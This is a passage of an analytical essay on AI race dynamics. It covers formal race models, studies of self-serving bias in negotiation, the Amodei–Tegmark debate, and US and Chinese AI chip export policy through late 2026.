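A thought experiment separates the three explanations. If Washington and Beijing could read each other's intentions, and knew that those intentions would never change, most of the security dilemma would disappear. The commitment problem would remain if either side intended to take advantage whenever it could. If a world police force could also enforce any treaty, the commitment problem would disappear too. A government might still turn down a treaty that helped its rival more, but if Powell is right, it would have much less reason to, because the police would also stop the rival from using its gains in a war.

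### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans have called for a national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, to reach advanced AI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two assumptions behind such a race are also the reasons it would fail. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed enough to know this. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states care above all about their own survival.

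On these assumptions, China might attack an American project before it succeeded, perhaps using only conventional weapons or hacking in the hope of avoiding nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no one to race against. The United States might hide the project, but its demand for power, chips and researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win the race, but only if it was so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because the American project speeds up China's if Chinese spies can steal the results, and gives China more reason to attack if they can't.

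Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumptions make the builders more likely to lose control of a superintelligence, though they take no position on how likely that is overall. Other states could match or interrupt a gradual advance, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, which leaves little time for safety work.

Even an AI system that obeyed its owners would be dangerous at home. A company, official or agency that controlled a system capable of defeating China's armed forces could also use it to overpower American courts and legislators. A project meant to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian rivals might therefore end it in the United States.

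Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (Their table makes sense only if the column player's payoff is listed first in each cell.) With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that even imperfect verification could sustain an agreement.

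The weakest step is the claim that any non-negligible danger would make both states prefer mutual restraint. This is true only of a state that wants nothing more than survival, because mutual restraint already keeps it safe and winning would add nothing to justify the extra risk. A state that also wants what victory would bring may accept some danger to get it. In the Share or Keep game, such a state gives up on building alone only when the risk passes 40 per cent. Dario Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" suggests that some Americans want considerably more than survival.

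Katzke and Futerman also treat each state as a single actor, but what is best for a country's citizens may not be best for the people who decide for it. Concentrating power at home, for example, harms citizens but benefits those who hold the power. Fearon lists this conflict of interest among the general explanations of war, because leaders can enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He sets this explanation aside in his article but considers it very important in practice.

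A leader's private interests could change which game a country is playing. Suppose citizens value sole control at 10, but a president values it at 14 because it would also secure his position at home. With *q* = 0.5, building alone is worth 5 to the citizens and 7 to the president, while sharing is worth 6 to both. The citizens would rather share, so they face a trust dilemma. The president, who makes the decision, would rather build alone, so he faces a prisoner's dilemma.

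In practice, the two states might never face a clear choice between cooperating and defecting. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI, so that a state could give up one and keep the other. But commercial systems might improve step by step until they reached superintelligence, with each step profitable and no government having decided to race.

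### Models of the race

The game above takes *q* and *p* as given. Formal models of AI races try to derive the danger from the way competitors trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, began this literature. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's precautions determine the risk of disaster. The risk can rise with the number of teams and with enmity, which measures how much a team dislikes a rival's victory and so resembles *k*. It also rises when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that learns it is in a close race has more reason to take fewer precautions.

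The model does not cover the incentives that lead teams to invest in a race, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out. Their own model, published by RAND, has two identical countries. Each develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. (By AGI they mean AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks, and they assume that it arrives as a sharp break from earlier AI.) The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

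(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If *c* is larger, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual acceleration is stable too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the structure of a trust dilemma.

The formula implies that even a fairly small risk of catastrophe can outweigh the gain from accelerating. Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 4, and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. The expected gain from accelerating is then only 1.2, while an added 2 per cent risk of a catastrophe valued at −100 is an expected loss of 2. In the Share or Keep game the risk had to reach 40 per cent, mainly because building alone brought the whole prize, while here accelerating only improves the odds. Advocates of racing who point to the size of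 the prize should also say how much accelerating would raise the chance of winning it.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. If AGI is probably many rounds away, each country can discourage the other from cheating by threatening to accelerate permanently. This works only if both countries do better in the meantime under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. As with the gunslingers, the threat weakens as AGI comes closer, because a country that cheats and builds AGI first is never punished. This suggests that agreements are easiest to sustain while AGI still seems far off, which is also when they seem least urgent.

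In their game, Abraham and colleagues assume that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country therefore adds no danger by following a rival that has accelerated, so it always follows. The researchers acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms instead of countries. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway because doom would harm a firm that dropped out as much as one that stayed in. Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate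 and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Two firms compete for a prize of 10, with a 40 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the prize and cost each firm 30. Even a firm certain to win would expect 6 − 12 = −6. A firm with an even chance of winning expects 3 − 12 = −9 if it stays in, and −12 if it drops out and its rival carries on just as dangerously. So it stays in, although both firms would be better off if neither built anything. Dropping out makes sense only if doing so would bring the risk below 30 per cent.

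In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra money on safety. Above the critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. If one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its competitors slow down too. Firms may also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds all of them relieves the pressure on each.

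*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion and calls the range of conditions in which firms race at a loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. The damage would fall equally on the firm that finishes first and the one that finishes second, so it gives neither a reason to prefer second place. Legal liability can affect that choice because it falls only on the firm at fault, and the paper finds that well-designed liability would deter unsafe deployment.

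Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find nearly the opposite, that greater danger favours restraint with no government involved. In their model, two firms continually adjust their speed while a safe level of capability rises steadily. Danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond that level, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study when the danger is low, but it is no longer an equilibrium when the danger is high, and the firms can then keep to a safe pace. In between, either can happen.

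The disagreement is about how much a competitor reduces its own risk by holding back. In the suicide region, holding back makes no difference to that risk, so fear of catastrophe gives no reason to do it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses stops the frontier from advancing until its rival catches up, so pausing does protect the leader. Which is closer to reality probably depends on how many serious competitors there are and how far apart they are. A single leader with a long lead can reduce its own risk much more by slowing down than one of five evenly matched firms can.

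The models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and his co-authors find that knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The results differ because each team in the earlier model chooses its precautions only once, so it can use what it knows about rivals only to decide how hard to race. When firms can react to each other, they can also use this knowledge to catch cheating early.

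*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. It models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on how much compute each may devote to making models more capable, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4 per cent. A laboratory that adopts the limit alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

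These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan states that they are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into capabilities research, then sets the strength of competition at whatever level would make them choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be if real laboratories were that fast for the reasons it includes, but it can't show that competition is what makes them fast. No strength of competition fits the assumption about compute if the transition is shorter than about 13 months.

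All these models show which quantities decide whether rivals share, but the values are assumptions. Nobody has measured *k* for the Chinese or American government, or found out how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, which they probably don't. Suppose one state puts *q* at 0.3 and the other puts it at 0.5. The first keeps control whatever it expects its rival to do. The second would rather share, but it can see that the first won't, so it also keeps control to get 2 rather than 0. Two states can therefore end up in a race when only one government thinks the danger is low.

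## Self-serving judgement: why each actor trusts itself most

Step 4 of the argument claims that each actor's mistakes tend to favour itself. This is more specific than saying that two governments disagree about the danger of building alone, which may happen simply because they have seen different evidence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says that companies in the AI race wrongly see themselves as responsible stewards of the power AI brings, and that nations wrongly see themselves as guardians who must keep it from hostile rivals. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people judge themselves this generously, though not with AI in mind.

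Psychologists have described several related errors. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. Overconfidence means thinking something is more likely than the facts justify, as when a tennis player expects to win three matches in four and loses them all. Reactive devaluation means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. In-group favouritism means judging one's own group more kindly than others. In a 1954 study, Hastorf and Cantril asked Princeton and Dartmouth students to count the fouls in a bad-tempered football game between their universities. Students from each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than students from the other university did.

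These biases all make acting alone look better. Overconfidence raises an actor's estimate of its chance of winning. In-group favouritism raises the value it places on controlling AI itself, and reactive devaluation lowers the value it places on any shared arrangement that a rival proposes. Motivated reasoning can have all three effects.

### A lawsuit with one set of documents

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students bargain in pairs over a lawsuit in which a plaintiff demanded $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The researchers assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant at random and gave both sides the same 27 pages of evidence. Each pair had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each student $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they failed, the plaintiff would get whatever a judge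 had awarded after reading the same file. (The award was $30,560, which the students didn't know.)

Before bargaining, the students guessed how much the judge would award, and accurate guesses earned a reward. In the pairs that bargained without special preparation, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than defendants. Neither side had private information and the roles were assigned at random, so the roles themselves must have caused most of the gap.

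A gap like this can block a deal that would help both sides. With five minutes left, settling saves a pair at most $10,000 in fees. If the plaintiff expects the judge to award over $10,000 more than the defendant expects, no settlement will look better to both than waiting for the judge. In the pairs that failed to settle, the two sides' guesses had differed by $41,800 on average, compared with $6,562 in the pairs that settled.

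The researchers asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before they began.

| | No preparation | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The effect is large, but the experiment was small. The 35 per cent represents nine pairs and the 4 per cent represents one. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that the students may also have picked up on what the researchers hoped to see.

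Simply telling people about the bias had no effect in the group's earlier experiments. Students who had learned about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Telling governments about the bias might therefore only give each one another reason to distrust its rival.

*Overcoming the barrier of narrative adherence in conflicts* reports more encouraging results from a set of studies among Israelis. Hawkish Jewish and Palestinian Israelis said they were more open to the other side's account of the conflict after learning about naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is and that people who disagree must be biased. Doves reported no change. But the hawks risked nothing by saying they were more open, whereas the students in the lawsuit experiment had course grades at stake.

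Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, a form of motivated reasoning. They also report a similar bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky gave a simulated injury case to 468 students at twelve American law schools. They regard the average tendency as established and looked for differences between individuals. The bias isn't universal, though. Clark and Friesen (2005), for example, found evidence of pessimism in some settings.

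### The same proposal under another name

During the Cold War, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. That share was 10 points higher for Reagan than for the analysts but 36 points lower for Gorbachev, so distrust of the rival had a much larger effect than loyalty to the president.

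*Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same pattern in another conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks, but not doves, also thought a proposal was relatively bad for their own people when they believed Israel's dovish government had made it. Ross, who also worked on these studies, said Israelis preferred a Palestinian plan labelled Israeli to an Israeli plan labelled Palestinian, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*.

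A third study by Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. American officials could easily see a limit on AI training runs as prudent if Britain proposed it, but as an attempt to "stop our progress", in Trump's words, if China did.

One remedy might be to have a third party make the proposal. Maoz found in 1999 that people judged a compromise more favourably when news reports described it as an American appeal than when they described it as a Palestinian one. Middle powers could perhaps play this role for an AI agreement by sponsoring a text that neither Washington nor Beijing could accept from the other. But rivals also watch each other's reactions. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews' opinion of their own side's concession depended on whether they read that the Palestinians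 had accepted or rejected it.

Marking down a rival's proposal can be reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, it makes sense to consider who supports it. Suppose that a treaty is worth 4 to a government unless it contains a hidden loophole, in which case it is worth −10. If a neutral body wrote the treaty, the government puts the chance of a loophole at 10 per cent, so it values the treaty at 2.6. If a rival wrote it, the government puts the chance at 50 per cent and values the treaty at −3. The government can reasonably accept the first treaty and reject the second, even if the texts are identical. The pedestrians had no way to check Gorbachev's plan for loopholes, so part of that 36-point drop may have been sensible caution.

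### Confidence and aggression

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012), in *Dead Certain*, describe an earlier experiment in which people played political leaders in networked war games. Men, but not women, overestimated their chance of success, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Some players may only have been trying to win a game, so the researchers also tested more realistic crises. They asked 130 men at a Californian university how, as US president, they would respond to a hijacked airliner, a resurgent Taliban and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. For each crisis, the men chose whether to make a concession, negotiate or attack, then rated how likely their choice was to succeed. The more confident men chose more aggressive policies.

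This second study measured confidence but couldn't measure overconfidence, because nobody can say whether an imaginary hostage rescue would have worked. It also doesn't establish whether the confidence came before the decision to attack, since a man who had already decided to attack may have then talked himself into thinking it would succeed.

Overconfidence may even be useful. *Dead Certain* mentions the idea that it helps people bluff opponents and win over the undecided, and *Fortune Favours the Bold* uses a computer simulation to argue that it can bring advantages in war. A founder who overrates his company's chances might attract engineers and investors who would ignore a more realistic one. But if his overconfidence also led him to take more risks with safety, other people would bear much of the harm.

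None of these experiments was about AI or giving up control of a powerful technology, and most of the participants were students. Experience might not help much, since Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that professional negotiators and trial lawyers may have the same bias. They doubt that going to court teaches people to correct it, because a litigant would have to lose many times before blaming his own judgement instead of the judges. No leader will have had any practice at governing a superintelligence. The experiments make it plausible that governments and AI companies overrate themselves, but we can't infer from them by how much.

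### The name-swap test

The lawsuit experiment could reveal an error because the researchers assigned the roles at random. Nobody can assign governments' roles at random, but a reader can run a similar test on an argument about who should control AI by swapping the actors' names, keeping the facts the same, and checking whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the conclusion depends partly on which actor is named.

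As the treaty example showed, a name can stand for relevant facts, such as a rival's history of breaking agreements or unusual skill at hiding projects. Whoever runs the test should write these facts down before swapping the names, and move the facts with the names. Justified distrust will then pass the test, because anyone with the same record would get the same verdict.

Any competitor could claim "it is safer if we build it first", and the claim includes no reason to believe it. A company might add that it spends heavily on safety and would stop if its tests went badly. The test of this argument is whether the company would be content for a competitor with the same budget and the same promise to finish first. If it objects that the competitor might break the promise, it needs to explain why its own promise is more reliable. Good intentions are not enough, because the competitor can claim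 those too. The company could instead point to an outside body with the power to make it stop, or to a time when it stopped even though stopping set it back.

A government might say that it should build superintelligence first because it answers to voters and courts. Many Americans who make this argument about China would presumably want China to lead if it had free elections and independent courts and the United States did not, so they may be applying the principle consistently. France is a harder test because it is also a democracy. An American who would be unhappy to see France build superintelligence first must have some reason besides democracy. Another test is whether the same person would still want the United States to build it first if the party they oppose held the White House.

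The test doesn't detect self-serving choices of criteria. Messick and Sentis (1979) told people that one person had earned $25 for seven hours' work and asked what another should get for ten hours. The average answer was $35.24 among people told that they had done the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 among those told that they had done the seven. Equal hourly pay would give $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. Both rules are defensible, and on average people leaned towards the one that favoured them.

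An AI company with a large safety team may decide that safety research is what qualifies someone to build AGI, while a government may decide that elections or political stability matter most. Each could apply its criterion consistently and still have chosen it because it favors them. Agreeing on criteria before comparing the candidates would help, although the main candidates already know their own strengths and could push for criteria that suit them.

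### The case for control by democracies

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essays that argued for a fast American programme, says that the core infrastructure for AGI "must be controlled by America, not some dictator in the Middle East". In an essay the same year, quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, Amodei proposed a broader arrangement. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and restrict its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported its strategy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same offer.

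The best argument for this plan relies on democratic checks on power, not on Americans being wiser than anyone else. All governments make mistakes, but voters can remove a democratic government, courts can overrule it and journalists can expose what it does. A dictator faces much weaker checks, and advanced AI could remove one of the strongest, his need for soldiers and officials to obey him. A global institution that included dictatorships would give them a say over the technology, and if each member had a veto, it might be unable to act in an emergency. A coalition of democracies would avoid the first problem and reduce the second, and its members could restrain one another. Somebody in Uruguay with no AI company to promote could find this argument convincing, so the preference for democratic control is not simply a result of self-serving judgement.

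But this is a case for shared control among democracies, not for control by the United States alone, still less by any one company. Democratic governments also answer only to their own citizens, and Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Elections and court cases take months or years, while a secret AI project might move much faster.

The offer to share benefits also faces the commitment problem in step 3. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei argued that chip controls could create a temporary "unipolar world, where only the US and its allies have these models". He thought this lead might become "a durable advantage". Countries that fear being shut out for good therefore have a reason to build their own chips and look for other partners, even if the coalition is sincere.

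### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* that Amodei's plan would be disastrous regardless of which side was more democratic, because if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety. An ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, because he expects people to build AGI before they know how to control it. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI smarter than humans could take over. Unlike him, they predict that they will be able to keep control.

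Tegmark wants each country to adopt safety standards for its own companies out of self-interest. These would allow controllable AI built for specific purposes, which he calls tool AI, but block AGI until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety, as the makers of jet engines do. He thinks tool AI could deliver most of the benefits, so the world would lose little by waiting a couple of decades for AGI. A government that expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage won't accept the wait, and it will also want to know whether its rival is waiting. For that reason, one reader replied that the winning move is "agreement" rather than "not to play", as Tegmark had put it.

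Tegmark challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company is lying if it claims to have a plan but says it must hide it from competitors, since a company that lost the race would much prefer its competitor's AGI to be under control. This goes too far, because a company that expects to win might keep its methods secret to avoid also helping its competitors build more useful systems. The secrecy would still be dangerous, and it would leave outsiders unable to tell a company with a good plan from one that was fooling itself.

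He also says the argument for scaling quickly may serve companies that want to avoid regulation, and compares them with the tobacco and oil industries. He leaves this for a separate analysis, which is sensible because an argument that benefits these companies can still be correct.

### Facts and values

Another reader of *The Hopium Wars* suggested that the main disagreement is over whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acts to prevent it. These are a stranger's guesses, but they help separate the factual questions from the question of values.

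Suppose that a race by the democracies adds *l* percentage points to the chance of losing control of AI and takes *d* points off the chance of permanent dictatorship. Let *v* be how bad permanent dictatorship is compared with losing control, so that *v* = 1 means they are equally bad. Leaving everything else aside, racing is better when

*v* > *l* / *d*.

Someone with views like those the reader attributes to Amodei might put *l* at 20 and *d* at 50. Racing is then better if permanent dictatorship is more than 40 per cent as bad as losing control. Someone closer to Tegmark might put *l* at 60 and *d* at 20, and would race only if dictatorship were more than three times as bad as losing control. If losing control means human extinction, and extinction is worse than dictatorship, *v* is below 1, which rules out racing on the second set of numbers but not on the first.

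The values of *l* and *d* are matters of fact, but nobody knows them, and self-serving judgement can distort estimates of both. A developer may put *l* at 5 for its own project and at 40 for a competitor's. It could check for this bias by estimating the risk for a competitor with the same safeguards, or by listing the weaknesses in its own safety plan, as the students did with their lawsuits. Outside tests of its safeguards would provide better evidence.

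Evidence can't settle *v*, or what a good use of AI would be. Rival claims to be the best steward of AI contradict each other only if the rivals mean the same thing by "best". An American official who cares most about individual liberty and a Chinese official who cares most about social stability could each correctly conclude that their own government would do better by their own standard. They would still disagree if all their beliefs were accurate, so their disagreement is part of the conflict of interests.

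## National interest: what governments do and what their publics want

Officials who want their own country to control advanced AI usually say this is in the national interest. By that they may mean the security of the state (its ability to defend itself and make its own decisions) or what citizens want. They may really be serving the people in office, who want to stay there and take credit for successes. These interests can differ, as the earlier example of a president and his citizens showed.

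Governments also disagree internally about what security requires. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a new rule on AI chips. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule at all. If so, they disagreed about whether the national interest required it, despite having much the same facts.

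The most general American policy statements are consistent with several motives. An executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump has since said that the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" (quoted in Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). A president could say this because he wants to decide everything himself, fears China, or wants American companies to make money.

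In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. This rules out shared control through the UN but not agreements between governments. A year later, Washington agreed to the incident channel with China.

### Reading motives from who gets restricted

Officials seldom say which motive is strongest, but the details of their rules give some evidence. A government that mainly fears a rival will restrict the rival and anyone who supplies it, but not its own allies. One that wants control for its own sake will require allies to get permission too. One with commercial aims will sell to almost anyone, including rivals, and write exemptions that favour its own companies.

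Export controls specify who may have which technology. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 divided countries into three tiers. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), 18 allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could not buy them. Most countries, including India and Singapore, fell in between. The rule also required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exclusions for some allies.

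Fear of China explains the bottom tier. It partly explains the middle tier, because smugglers could operate through any of those countries, but it doesn't explain why the rule covered ordinary purchases by friendly governments. The rule as a whole looks like an attempt to keep control within a group of allies chosen by the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally did so in November 2026, which also ended the licence requirement for model weights.

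In between, Washington moved to allow sales of better chips to China. BIS's *News and Updates* records a policy change on 13 January 2026 that let officials decide case by case whether to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to Chinese customers. The chips had to pass independent testing in the United States, and the sales could not reduce the supply for American buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

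Allowing H200 sales to China looks mostly commercial. A government that believed a small lead in AI would soon become decisive would be unlikely to sell its rival the scarcest input to AI. But commercial motives don't explain one condition in the published rule, which caps total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The cap reflects a concern for relative gains, because it lets Nvidia profit from its Chinese customers as long as China gains less than the United States does.

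### The rule of November 2026

The rule BIS published on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't import. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

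The main provision applies worldwide. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China or another restricted country with computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 H200 chips. That limit covers serious AI development but not small customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites. Suppliers must also ask about a data centre's customers. If the operator won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew about any forbidden use.

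The provision can also reach chips outside the United States that a foreign company bought lawfully and installed long ago. If the company later starts renting them to Chinese customers on a large scale, it needs permission from Washington (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service its regulations did not cover.

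All this is consistent with fear of rival control, but the separate licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil is harder to explain that way. BIS chose these countries because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up in China, yet the requirement applies even to companies with no Chinese customers. The exempt American companies need only report their shipments monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

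The name-swapping test for self-serving arguments is useful here. The Straits Times article *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that the licence requirement covers any company in the five countries that is not headquartered in the United States. A Japanese or German company with a spotless record would need a licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia, while an American company with a worse record would not. The obvious defence is that American companies answer to American courts, so officials can punish them if chips go missing. That is a relevant difference between the companies, but it is also about control, since American companies are acceptable because Washington can give them orders.

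The Straits Times also reports that Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States, which would be a strange gap if the rule's only aim were to deny China computing power. The gap could be an oversight, since analysts told the newspaper that officials had rushed the rule and left errors in it. But it would also make sense if the government didn't mind Chinese companies using American chips as long as it could monitor them and cut off their access. The leases would also bring in rent for American data centre owners.

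So fear of China best explains why the rule exists, but who escapes it has more to do with Washington's wish to keep control of AI and the commercial interests of American companies. Leaders' own interests may have affected the timing. The rule came out as Trump was setting off to meet Xi in China, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that the rule could give Trump a "fresh bargaining chip" (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*). This is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, Washington might trade away part of the rule for something unrelated to AI, which would be odd if the rule were essential to national security.

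The United Arab Emirates got much better terms than Malaysia. In July 2026 BIS let the Emirati government and certain approved companies import AI chips without licences. Its announcement mentions the country's military partnership with the United States, its support for an American operation in the Middle East, its efforts to stop diversion, and its promise to match its AI investments with investments in American data centres. The November rule requires licences for the Emirates too, but keeps an exception for preapproved companies.

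This case shows a government selling access for money and military help. It also shows that American practice has little to do with the argument that democracies should control AI. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep the infrastructure for AGI from Middle Eastern dictators, but approved companies in the Emirates, a monarchy, now have easier access to it than most companies in Brazil, a democracy. Access seems to depend on whether a government will cooperate with Washington and keep the chips from China.

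### China's offer and China's controls

China officially favours international cooperation on AI, in apparent contrast to the United States. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. Under the ranking in step 2, this proposal would suggest that China prefers shared control. A simpler explanation is that China expects to lose the race, which would give it more reason to propose sharing even if it would much rather win. The proposal would also earn it some goodwill from countries that have to wait for US licences.

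China's use of its rare earths also points more to fear of American control than to a plan to control AI alone. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which chip and magnet makers need. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of exports for advanced chips. It suspended the rules a month later as part of a trade truce. The rules closely resembled American chip controls, and China used them mainly as a counter-threat.

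Chinese regulators also reportedly told large technology companies in 2025 to stop buying some of the chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This suggests that maximizing its companies' computing power was not the government's only goal. It may have feared that foreign supplies would later be cut off, or wanted to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. These two motives are almost impossible to tell apart here, because a domestic chip industry would serve both.

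American policymakers also fear dependence on Chinese AI. Singh reports that they have discussed restricting Chinese models with published weights, and that Chinese developers are worried about such restrictions. Anyone can download and run these models without Beijing's permission, so a ban would do less to prevent Chinese control than to protect American companies from competition with free models. Officials might still worry about hidden flaws in the models.

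### Foreign access to restricted models

Chips are only one part of the supply. Most countries will never train a frontier model, so they need access to somebody else's. In June 2026 they learned that this access could change quickly.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Earlier administrations had restricted chips and supercomputers, but not access to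 an American company's models on this scale.

The order made no exception for allies, so a British bank and a Canadian hospital lost access on the same evening as a Chinese military hacker. This is the strongest sign of own control in any of these cases on the test of who gets restricted. But an emergency order is weaker evidence of what a government wants than a rule that took months to write. Officials reportedly believed that users could bypass a safeguard in Fable 5, and they may have cut everyone off only because they had no quick way to cut off just the dangerous users.

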